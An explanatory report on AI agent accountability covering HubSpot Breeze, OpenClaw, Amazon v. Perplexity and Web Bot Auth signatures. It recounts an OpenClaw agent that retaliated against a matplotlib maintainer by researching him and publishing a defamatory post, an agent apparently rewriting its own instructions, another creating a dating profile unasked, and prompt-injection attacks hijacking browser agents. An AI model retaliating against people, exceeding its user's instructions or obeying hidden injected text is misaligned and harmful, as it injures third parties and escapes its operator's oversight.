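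A penetration test reveals more about the agent's behaviour if the testers try to manipulate the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in an email. Without the test's methods and results, customers cannot know whether Packetlabs did this or tested only the software around the agent, or what it found. Even a thorough test of this kind would look for successful attacks, so it could miss errors that occur without an attacker, such as the cartridge error.

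HubSpot's *Process Automation*, part of its series of AI "model cards", has the same limitation. Its entry for the customer agent lists three security frameworks but no figures on how often the agent gives wrong answers. The document would be more useful to the shop if it reported the error rate on a fixed set of policy questions before and after each model change.

Staufer and colleagues list two comparable platforms, Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow AI Agents, among the eight products with known incidents or reported security concerns. They also found that 18 of the 30 products had a programme through which outsiders could report flaws. The division of responsibility affects how problems are fixed, because a builder can repair a flaw in its own software for all its customers, but each business may have to correct unsafe settings separately.

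### Few models and little trust

Staufer and colleagues warn that many products' shared dependence on GPT, Claude and Gemini exposes them to price rises, outages and model faults. Under HubSpot's contract, customers bear part of this risk, because when an AI provider's failure takes HubSpot's AI features offline, the downtime does not count against the company's promise of 99.95% uptime.

Using several suppliers reduces dependence on each. Nine of the 30 products in the Index let customers choose among model providers. But the supplier's name does not always identify the model. ServiceNow, for example, lists "AWS Anthropic" as the provider of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, so Amazon's place on HubSpot's list could likewise mean that Breeze uses a model Amazon did not train.

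Evaluators have only a few models to examine, and if they find that one tends to overlook exceptions in a policy, every builder that uses it can benefit. They are less likely to find an error that occurs only when that model works with HubSpot's instructions and the shop's old returns page. Staufer and colleagues therefore warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers.

Staufer and colleagues also see a possible benefit in the lack of trust between layers. A builder that cannot inspect the model or foresee what customers will do with it has a reason to design safeguards that work even if both go wrong. Breeze has several such safeguards. Custom agents start without permission to change records, and automated runs have only the permissions of the agent's owner. HubSpot also used Purple Llama, Meta's set of safety tools, as a protective layer around the model.

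The argument is strongest for actions that a builder can block with a fixed rule. If a faulty model tries to change a customer record without permission, HubSpot's software can block the change, whatever caused the error. The wrong answer about the cartridge is harder to block because the shop has authorised the agent to answer questions about returns. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the answer with the shop's policy, either by testing the agent beforehand or by reading its replies before they go out.

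## OpenClaw: an open-source agent run by its user

OpenClaw is free, open-source agent software that people install on their own machines, connect to a foundation model of their choice and give access to their accounts and files. One person can set it up, whereas a HubSpot Breeze agent depends on several companies. Whoever installs OpenClaw is both deployer and user, and can also do part of the agent builder's job by rewriting the agent's instructions or code. OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, a few weeks after the cut-off date of the 2025 AI Agent Index.

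### What the software does

A program called the Gateway runs continuously on the user's machine. It handles the agent's sessions, connections to messaging apps and tool calls (*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, 2026). The user writes to the agent in an app such as Signal or Telegram. The model that selects the agent's next action may belong to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or be an open model on the user's computer.

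*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. The agent reads the user's Slack or WhatsApp messages, picks out the tasks, and may then carry some of them out, such as by scheduling a meeting or sending a follow-up message. People also use OpenClaw to manage calendars and to book and check into flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

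Users can extend the agent with "skills", which the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes as small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for repeated tasks. A separate text file, the "soul document", sets out the agent's personality. The default version includes an instruction for the agent to update the file over time, so an agent may follow instructions its user never wrote.

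Some early users bought a Mac Mini just for OpenClaw, so that a mistake could not damage their main computer. But they were still connecting the agent to their private email, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog, and a separate computer does not protect an inbox that the agent can open.

### From weekend project to foundation

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It later became Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic asked for a change. According to the OpenClaw website, the project was renamed Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. When Steinberger announced the final name on the OpenClaw blog, the project had more than 100,000 GitHub stars and had drawn two million visitors in one week. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars.

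Moltbook brought OpenClaw more attention. Matt Schlicht launched this internet forum on 28 January 2026 for AI agents to post on while humans only read. Ordinary websites struggle to recognise agents, but Moltbook at first had no way to check that a poster was one. It introduced a test to keep humans out in February. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts about the site on X were fake, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Stories from Moltbook are therefore poor evidence of what agents do unprompted. Meta now owns the site, which is still active.

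Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenClaw passed to a US non-profit with paid staff. According to the OpenClaw Foundation's announcement, its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. The foundation presents itself as neutral between AI companies, but it says in the same announcement that Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, "keeps making the calls".

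OpenClaw is still in active development. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August and included changes to installation, memory, skills and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Another release followed in October.

It is unclear from public data how many OpenClaw agents are running. The foundation reports 4.5 million "new claws" a week but does not define the term or explain how it counts them. That rate would produce more than 100 million in six months, so the figure probably includes many repeat installations and agents that people soon abandon. It also does not show how many agents run with a sandbox, require approval for risky steps or have access to a bank account. GitHub stars do not measure use either, since people can star a project without installing it.

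### Which controls disappear, and which remain

When people run OpenClaw themselves, no company operates the agent, and four controls that a company could provide disappear or become the user's choice.

The first gap is the lack of a central log. In the safety audit, researchers could record every step their test agent took because they ran it themselves. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent has no access to such a record and no company to ask for it.

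The foundation also cannot recall a faulty version. It can publish a corrected one, but it cannot make anyone install it, and it cannot turn off copies on private computers.

Individual OpenClaw agents also have no published contact. The project's GitHub page explains how to report vulnerabilities to OpenClaw, which helps with a flaw in the code but not with a complaint about what one person's agent did.

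OpenClaw has no uniform approval setting, so one user may confirm every email while another lets the agent send email without confirmation. Even in version 2.0, the sandbox for running untrusted code is off by default.

All four come from how people run OpenClaw, not from its code. Microsoft has used the same code to build Scout, a company product with its own security controls.

Other parties still have some power over a privately run agent:

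- The model developer can refuse a request or close the user's account. This works less well if the user switches between developers, and not at all if the model runs on the user's own computer.
- A hosting provider can suspend the rented machine, account or website that the agent uses. It first has to learn that something is wrong.
- ClawHub, the registry where people share skills, can remove a harmful one. That does not delete copies that people have already installed.
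- The user can stop the agent, cut its permissions or disconnect its accounts. No other party has as much control, but the user has to be paying attention.

Organisations can also ban the software from their own computers. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks. Such a ban protects the organisation's data but does not affect agents that other people run.

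### Harmful skills in the registry

The registry was an early weak point. SOCRadar's *What Is Clawdbot and Is It Actually Safe to Run* (2026), a security company's guide to the software, reports 341 malicious ClawHub skills that stole users' data as of 3 February, four days after the final change of name. This figure does not show how many users were affected, and one popular skill could do more damage than hundreds that nobody installed. Researchers at Cisco separately tested one third-party skill, found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge, and concluded that the registry did not vet submissions adequately.

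OpenClaw has since put more people on the problem. According to the foundation's announcement, the Chinese technology company Tencent has supplied full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and its security team now shares information about vulnerabilities directly with the project. The announcement does not give the number of skills checked or removed, so it is hard to judge how much safer the registry has become.

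### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Unlike someone who installs a bad skill, Scott Shambaugh had not chosen to run OpenClaw. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Because of a surge in poor AI-generated contributions, the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the changes.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent, using a GitHub account under the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib. Willison noted at the time that it was a minor performance improvement for an issue that the project had labelled as a good task for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the request under the project's rule. The agent then researched his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and of fearing competition. It also linked to the post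 in the discussion of its rejected code.

Shambaugh told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) and several follow-up posts. He wrote that the attack presented invented details as fact, and worried that an employer's AI system might later find it and treat it as reliable.

At first he knew only the account, its public activity and the blog. He then reconstructed the agent's GitHub activity using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The Shamblog's *Forensics and More Fallout* reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody had told it to retaliate, because its operator could have done so in one short message.

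The operator who ran the agent made contact six days after the attack but remained anonymous. According to The Shamblog's *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions did not protect Shambaugh, and they made the agent harder for others to trace.

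The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". In the soul document, the agent was described as a "scientific programming God" and instructed not to back down when it was right. The operator did not know when some of the lines, including the one about not backing down, were added, so the agent may have added them itself.

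Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, which makes the last possibility less far-fetched. His percentages are one careful person's judgement. The operator's statement cannot be checked, and the only activity record available to outsiders covers the agent's actions on GitHub.

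Shambaugh argues that who was responsible for the attack matters less than people think. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports his view that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse a request to retaliate, while this agent had no such guardrails. But OpenClaw is a scaffold that can run on the same models as ChatGPT or Claude, so it may keep refusals that depend on the model. It does not keep any extra checks in the company's own product. His broader point still holds, because the attack was easy to produce and its target could not trace it.

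### What Shambaugh could do about it

Shambaugh could reject the code because he helped to run the project that received it, but he had no such power over the agent's blog. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but only after the operator had chosen to contact him, and the account then became inactive.

GitHub hosted both the account and the blog, so it could remove them. Shambaugh asked it to keep the account as a public record. A victim may want harmful material taken down but also need it as evidence, and when no company holds the agent's logs, the agent's public activity may be the only evidence available.

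Publishing his own account quickly helped him most. He says he could do this because he had the time and expertise to spend hours on it that day and recognised at once that the author was an agent. Most people would be less prepared to respond this way.

The operator's name never became public. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. GitHub and the model providers may hold details that could identify the operator, though getting them would probably take a court order. Without a name, it is hard to bring a defamation claim.

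### Open code and accountability

The case also shows an advantage of open software. Because OpenClaw's default soul document is public, Shambaugh could see what had changed in the version the operator shared. For the safety audit, researchers could likewise run the whole agent and record its actions without asking a company for access. The foundation promises an agent that "answers to you and you alone", and users can change suppliers, read the code and decide what the agent may do.

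Outsiders cannot tell from OpenClaw's code who is running a particular copy or what they have told it to do. Users can also lose track of what their own agents are doing. Jack Luo, a computer science student, connected an OpenClaw agent to several sites for agents and later discovered that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening potential matches, which he had not explicitly asked it to do.

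Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, make their operators liable and require platforms to enforce both. A US appeals court has since taken a step towards personal responsibility, ruling in summer 2026 that, under federal hacking law, a person and not the agent does the "accessing". Mike Masnick (2026) writes on the blog Techdirt that the challenge is to work out which person, something Shambaugh could not do.

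A bill led by US Senator Mark Warner would require agent providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, CyberScoop reports. The requirement would be easier to apply to a company with customer accounts than to free software that anyone can copy, because it is unclear who would count as the provider of an agent like MJ Rathbun. Cryptographic signatures could help websites recognise agents, but someone who runs their own agent can omit the signature.

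Platforms like GitHub are better placed to enforce such a rule, since an agent needs an account there before it can propose code or publish a blog. They could require a verified person behind every automated account. But an agent can pass for a human user, so the rule might only work if human users also had to prove their identity, and many of them have good reasons to stay anonymous.

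## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a website can refuse an agent

Unlike Shambaugh with MJ Rathbun, Amazon knew which company had built the agent shopping in its store, but it still hasn't managed to keep the agent out through the courts. The agent is the Assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity and one of the thirty products in the 2025 AI Agent Index. On 4 August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that federal anti-hacking law probably doesn't help Amazon, because the shopper, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers. The lawsuit continues, and Amazon can still refuse the agent through its terms of service and technical blocks.

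### robots.txt and the human assistant

The dispute over agents on websites began with robots.txt, the voluntary rules that Koster devised for crawlers. A crawler may fetch millions of pages that no particular reader has requested, whereas an agent looking up the price of a printer cartridge opens a few pages for one person who wants to buy it.

Perplexity argues that such an agent does the work of a human assistant. People don't expect an assistant to read robots.txt before opening a shop's website, and they wouldn't read it themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity says that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Google's documentation for website owners similarly says that its tools generally ignore robots.txt when they fetch a page at a user's request.

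Amazon instead likens shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On this view, the agent is a business standing between the shop and its customer. Amazon also has money at stake, since an agent can skip the advertisements and personal recommendations on Amazon's pages.

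The human-assistant argument is persuasive about why an agent opens a page, but it does not settle whether the agent should identify itself. A shopkeeper can ask a human assistant who sent them, and can recognise one who has already been asked to leave. A website can do neither when an agent's requests look like ordinary Chrome traffic.

Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites, accused Perplexity of this kind of disguise in August 2025. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, barred all automated visitors in robots.txt and asked Perplexity's service about them. Perplexity answered with details of their contents. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, an undeclared one took over, posing as Chrome on a Mac and using IP addresses outside the company's published range. It put this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests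 a day, against 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling when robots.txt disallowed it.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused an assistant acting for users with a crawler, and had wrongly attributed to Perplexity traffic from BrowserBase, a separate company that runs browsers in the cloud. Cloudflare's test began with a person asking a question, so it shows that Perplexity fetched pages for a user against the site owner's wishes, a practice Perplexity defends, but not that it collected pages in bulk. A site operator also cannot tell from its own logs who sent the millions of disguised requests.

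Wider measurements suggest that compliance with robots.txt is patchy. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while varying the rules in the file. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access and so has a commercial interest in the problem, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Counts like these depend mostly on bots that give their real names, and they do not separate out agents working for one user, so the compliance rate of those agents is unknown.

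Amazon's own file makes no exception for them. Digiday reported that in 2025 Amazon added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to the file, having already restricted crawlers from Perplexity and Anthropic and Google's Project Mariner agents. In November it also blocked ChatGPT-User, which ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail (2025).

### How the Assistant shops

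Comet looks like one program, but its parts run on different computers. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organisations in support of Perplexity, separates the browser, the Assistant inside it and the AI systems on Perplexity's servers. The appeals court found this description consistent with how both sides characterised the software. A request for a black cartridge under $40 would go roughly like this:

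1. The browser, on the shopper's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's AI systems work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as which product to open.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

The cycle resembles the loop in Codex but uses screenshots instead of command results. Perplexity's servers determine many of the steps but, according to this account, never contact Amazon's servers directly.

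The shopper's password also stays on the shopper's device, according to EFF. After sign-in, Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer on later visits, as it would with Chrome or Firefox. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, however, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Both accounts can be true, because the terms could permit collection that the software did not carry out.

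This design leaves Amazon with few ways to tell the Assistant's requests from the shopper's own, because they come from the shopper's computer and carry the shopper's cookie. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

### From the complaint to the refused rehearing

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. On 4 November 2025, four days after its letter, Amazon sued Perplexity in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case 3:25-cv-09514). It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

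In its complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent* (2025) quotes a passage in which Amazon called this a trespass that involved "code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also cited reports of security flaws in Comet. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, one of the reports described an attack that hijacks the browser's assistant to steal data. A less serious objection was that Comet did not let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way, a drawback that a shopper might knowingly accept.

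Perplexity answered that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is under way. Chesney found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. Chesney suspended the order for seven days so that Perplexity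 could seek a longer pause. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then paused it during the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network, so the ban probably had little effect on shoppers.

Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June. According to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), one of them worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law that long predates AI tools of this kind. On 4 August they cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. No federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the law applies to agentic AI, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

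Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement concerns the route of Comet's traffic, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the August decision depended. No court had examined the accusation when Amazon made it.

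### Why the hacking claim will probably fail

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation. It must also prove that Perplexity obtained information in this way and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's summary, sets out these conditions and shows that the appeal turned on the word "accessed". The court's reasoning runs as follows:

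1. The statute punishes unauthorised access, and to access a computer means to enter the system itself.
2. It punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be.
3. The user directs the Assistant, and the user's computer sends every request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and return instructions. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers.
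4. Since Perplexity did not access them, Amazon's claim against Perplexity will probably fail.

The second step could not have cleared Perplexity by itself, though it attracted much of the attention. The definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, so a company that enters a computer through a tool could still break the law. Perplexity benefited mainly from the third step, which depends on how the company built Comet.

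Amazon's strongest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company that let people manage several social media accounts in one place. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let Facebook withdraw the company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. The panel in the Comet case distinguished that decision because Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly rather than through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray adds that the earlier decision focused on permission and largely assumed that access had occurred.

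The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a district court found that a browser extension had not accessed Meta's computers by collecting data already on the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, because it chooses products and presses buttons. But in both cases, the software company's servers had no direct contact with the website's.

The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. Under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

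The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that it still applies only to a person who causes the unauthorised access. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the possibility that the Assistant would not find the best price. These findings were predictions based on an early record, so a trial could turn out differently.

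### An agent on a company's servers

The decision is much less helpful to an agent that runs somewhere else. Suppose an agent runs on its builder's servers, and in January an employee tells it to reorder cartridges whenever the office printer runs low. In June, it signs in to Amazon and places an order while everyone at the firm is asleep.

| Step in the court's reasoning | Comet | The printer agent |
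|---|---|---|
| Someone enters Amazon's computers | Yes, through a browser on the shopper's computer | Yes, through a browser on the builder's servers |
| The software is a tool, not a person | Yes | Yes, on the court's reading of the statute |
| The user does the accessing | Yes, by directing the task from their own computer | Doubtful, since the builder's servers send the requests and the instruction is five months old |
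| The hacking claim against the builder will probably fail | Yes | Uncertain, and Amazon's position is much stronger |

The court indicated that a different design might change the result. Cooley gives the examples of an AI company whose servers communicate directly with the website and one that exercises greater control over its agent.

The builder could still argue that the location of the servers should not matter, because the employee pressed the button in January. The analogy is to a copyright case that Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls in a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Cablevision recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button.

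That analogy works best if the employee told the agent to use Amazon. If the agent picked the shop, nobody at the firm directed it to Amazon's computers. The builder might then argue that it did not intend the visit either, which matters because the CFAA requires intentional access. That argument would be harder to make if the builder had already received a letter like the one Perplexity received.

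If a court found that the builder was accessing Amazon, it would have to decide whether the customer's permission is enough when the site has refused, a question the August ruling avoided. *Power Ventures* supports the site's position.

Greater autonomy does not always increase the builder's legal exposure, however. An OpenClaw agent can work all night on its own, but its requests still come from its owner's laptop. The court's reasoning would place responsibility on the owner, who may be hard to find. Ropes & Gray lists as an open question whether courts will keep treating agents as tools when they act with less direction. The hardest test will be agents that enter a site without any user's request, as some of OpenAI's did in 2026.

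### Amazon blocks Muse

A less extreme version of the server case has already arisen. Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in the US in September 2026, and people downloaded it more than 730,000 times within five days. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that each copy runs in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, within Meta's infrastructure. The user still asks for the purchase, but the agent no longer seems to reach the shop through the user's own computer.

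Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself, although Amazon's terms require agents to do so with a short text in each web request. Amazon also said that Muse appears to capture customers' passwords and can look through their account pages.

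Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, because a separate secure store supplies them. Deutscher adds that a second agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions such as purchases. Meta could still, in theory, read the contents of a user's virtual machine, but it was testing a version designed to prevent this, for release later in 2026.

Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's account, the agent does not identify itself. Traffic from a company's servers may be easier to spot than traffic from millions of home computers. If so, the design that carries the most legal risk for an agent builder under the CFAA is also the easiest for a website to block, and Comet's design is safer for the builder on both counts. Agent builders would then have a reason to send their traffic through users' computers, where websites have more trouble recognising it.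 TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI.

### Who should decide

Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity mainly because they feared how Amazon's reading of the law would affect other software. EFF argues in its brief that Congress wrote the CFAA to stop computer break-ins, and that Amazon's interpretation would let companies veto how the public uses web pages that anyone can open. The threat of criminal liability could also deter people from building useful tools, and a dominant retailer could use the law to block price-comparison services.

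The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief on the same side. The Knight Institute called the decision a win for "user control" and for independent journalism and research. Researchers often use automated tools to study what a platform shows its users, and the platform may not welcome the results.

These arguments are most convincing for public pages. EFF points out that most of Amazon's product pages don't require signing in. But buying something does, and Amazon complained specifically about password-protected accounts. An agent signed in to an account can spend the customer's money and see past orders, so a shop has better reasons to want to know about it there than on a public product page.

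Amazon's security argument has a similar limit. If a hidden instruction on a web page tricks an agent into buying the wrong thing, the shop has to deal with the consequences, and it cannot prepare for agents it does not recognise. This is a good reason to make agents identify themselves, but a weaker reason to ban an agent that does, especially when the shop offers a competing one. The appeals court gave weight to shoppers' interests, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

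Goldman sees no easy answer. Websites need some power to turn visitors away so they can fend off attacks, but they tend to claim more than they need. If every site could set legally binding conditions for entry, people might unknowingly break them on an ordinary day.

### What a site operator can still do

The judges kept their ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. That leaves a site operator with several options, each with a weakness:

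- It can state its rules in robots.txt and in its terms. The first is voluntary, and a shopper may never have read the second.
- It can block agents that it recognises. Ropes & Gray recommend bot detection, limits on the rate of requests and a rule that agents declare themselves. Detection can also turn away human customers by mistake.
- It can put sensitive pages behind a sign-in or another barrier. This does little against an agent like Comet, which uses the customer's own sign-in.
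- It can enforce its terms against customers who send agents. Amazon's notice to Muse users was a mild form of this, but few shops will want to sue the people who buy from them.
- It can sue the agent builder for breach of contract, for unfair competition or for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property. A contract claim first has to establish that the builder accepted the terms.

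A breach-of-contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not access "without authorization". LinkedIn then pursued hiQ for breaking its user agreement, as Ropes & Gray recounts. The district court found a breach, and the case ended in 2022 with a consent judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. But hiQ had also used fake profiles, whereas Comet's shoppers use their own accounts, so Amazon may find it harder to prove that Perplexity committed a breach.

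The shop that sells printer cartridges is in a weaker position than Amazon. It probably can't afford years of litigation or a team that studies traffic for signs of automation. It can easily block agents that identify themselves, but it then loses their orders while disguised agents keep buying. Cryptographic signatures would make the agents that identify themselves easier to recognise, but the shop would still have to decide which of them to admit.

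## Signed web requests: how an agent can prove who operates it

A website can treat agents differently only if it can tell them apart. An agent can help by attaching a digital signature to every request it sends. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the thirty products in the 2025 AI Agent Index that did this. Engineers are now developing the method into a standard called Web Bot Auth. A signature reliably links a request to a web address. The website still has to work out who is behind that address, which user sent the agent, what the user authorised and whether the agent behaves well.

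### Why names and addresses are weak evidence

A program that visits a website supplies its own user-agent string, so any program can copy ChatGPT's. The current draft of the standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), adds that an honest agent may have to present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly.

IP addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company. The agent builder can publish a list of its agent's addresses, but there is little to prove that the list comes from the builder. Cloud companies also share addresses between customers and reassign them, so Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, considers such lists out of date within a week. A builder could buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation.

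A password would be better evidence of who operates an agent, but the builder would have to set one up with every site the agent might visit. That is impractical when users can send the agent anywhere.

### How a signed request works

Signatures need no prior agreement between the agent builder and the website. The builder creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website. Software that holds the private key can sign a piece of text. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one.

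RFC 9421, a specification from February 2024, sets out how to sign web messages in general, and Web Bot Auth adapts it for automated visitors. Here is a request for a page at the printer cartridge shop, with invented values and simplified punctuation:

```
GET /cartridges/black
Host: cartridgeshop.example
Signature-Agent: agentbuilder.example
Signature-Input: covers (host, method, path, signature-agent)
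                 created 1796464800, expires 1796464860
                 keyid "k7Qd2x", tag "web-bot-auth"
Signature: mB4x9TzR...
```

The last three headers carry the proof:

- Signature-Agent gives the address where the shop can find the public key.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. In this case they are the shop's name, the method (GET, a request to read a page), the path of the page and the Signature-Agent line.
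- The creation and expiry times count seconds from the start of 1970. This signature lasts one minute, which is roughly what Cloudflare suggests, according to Rijo. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours.
- The key identifier is a fingerprint computed from the key itself, and the tag marks the signature as one made for Web Bot Auth.
- Signature holds the result of applying the private key to all of this.

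The shop, or a network such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, then makes these checks:

1. It reads the tag and can ignore signatures made for other purposes.
2. It looks for a stored copy of this key from agentbuilder.example. If it has none, it fetches the builder's list of public keys from a fixed location on that site.
3. It puts together the covered parts of the request that actually arrived and tests them against the signature. If someone has changed the path on the way, the test fails.
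4. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
5. It decides whether to admit, slow down or block the visitor.

The shop has to store each key with the address it came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on their own site, wait for the shop to store it, and use it to sign requests in the name of agentbuilder.example.

Agents can sign less than this one does, because the draft only requires a signature to cover the website's name and the Signature-Agent line. If an agent signs nothing else, anyone who obtains a copy of the request can reuse the signature for any page on the same site until it expires. A signature also doesn't normally cover the body of a request, which carries the contents of an order form. Someone who could alter the order in transit might therefore change one cartridge to forty without invalidating the signature. The builder can prevent this by also signing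 a digest, a short code computed from the body, but the draft doesn't require it.

Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, warned that the method might not be secure enough for this use. Patton and a colleague, Jonathan Hoyland, proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so a copied signature would not work on another connection.

### Web Bot Auth in 2026

Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a finished standard. Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots that July. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group in October. Under the charter in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), the group had until April 2026 to submit an authentication method for approval. It missed that date, and the document history of IETF's *HTTP Message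 Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted the draft only on 1 September.

Rijo's September 2026 survey of adoption lists a few large companies that sign:

- OpenAI signed the requests of ChatGPT agent, which it no longer offers.
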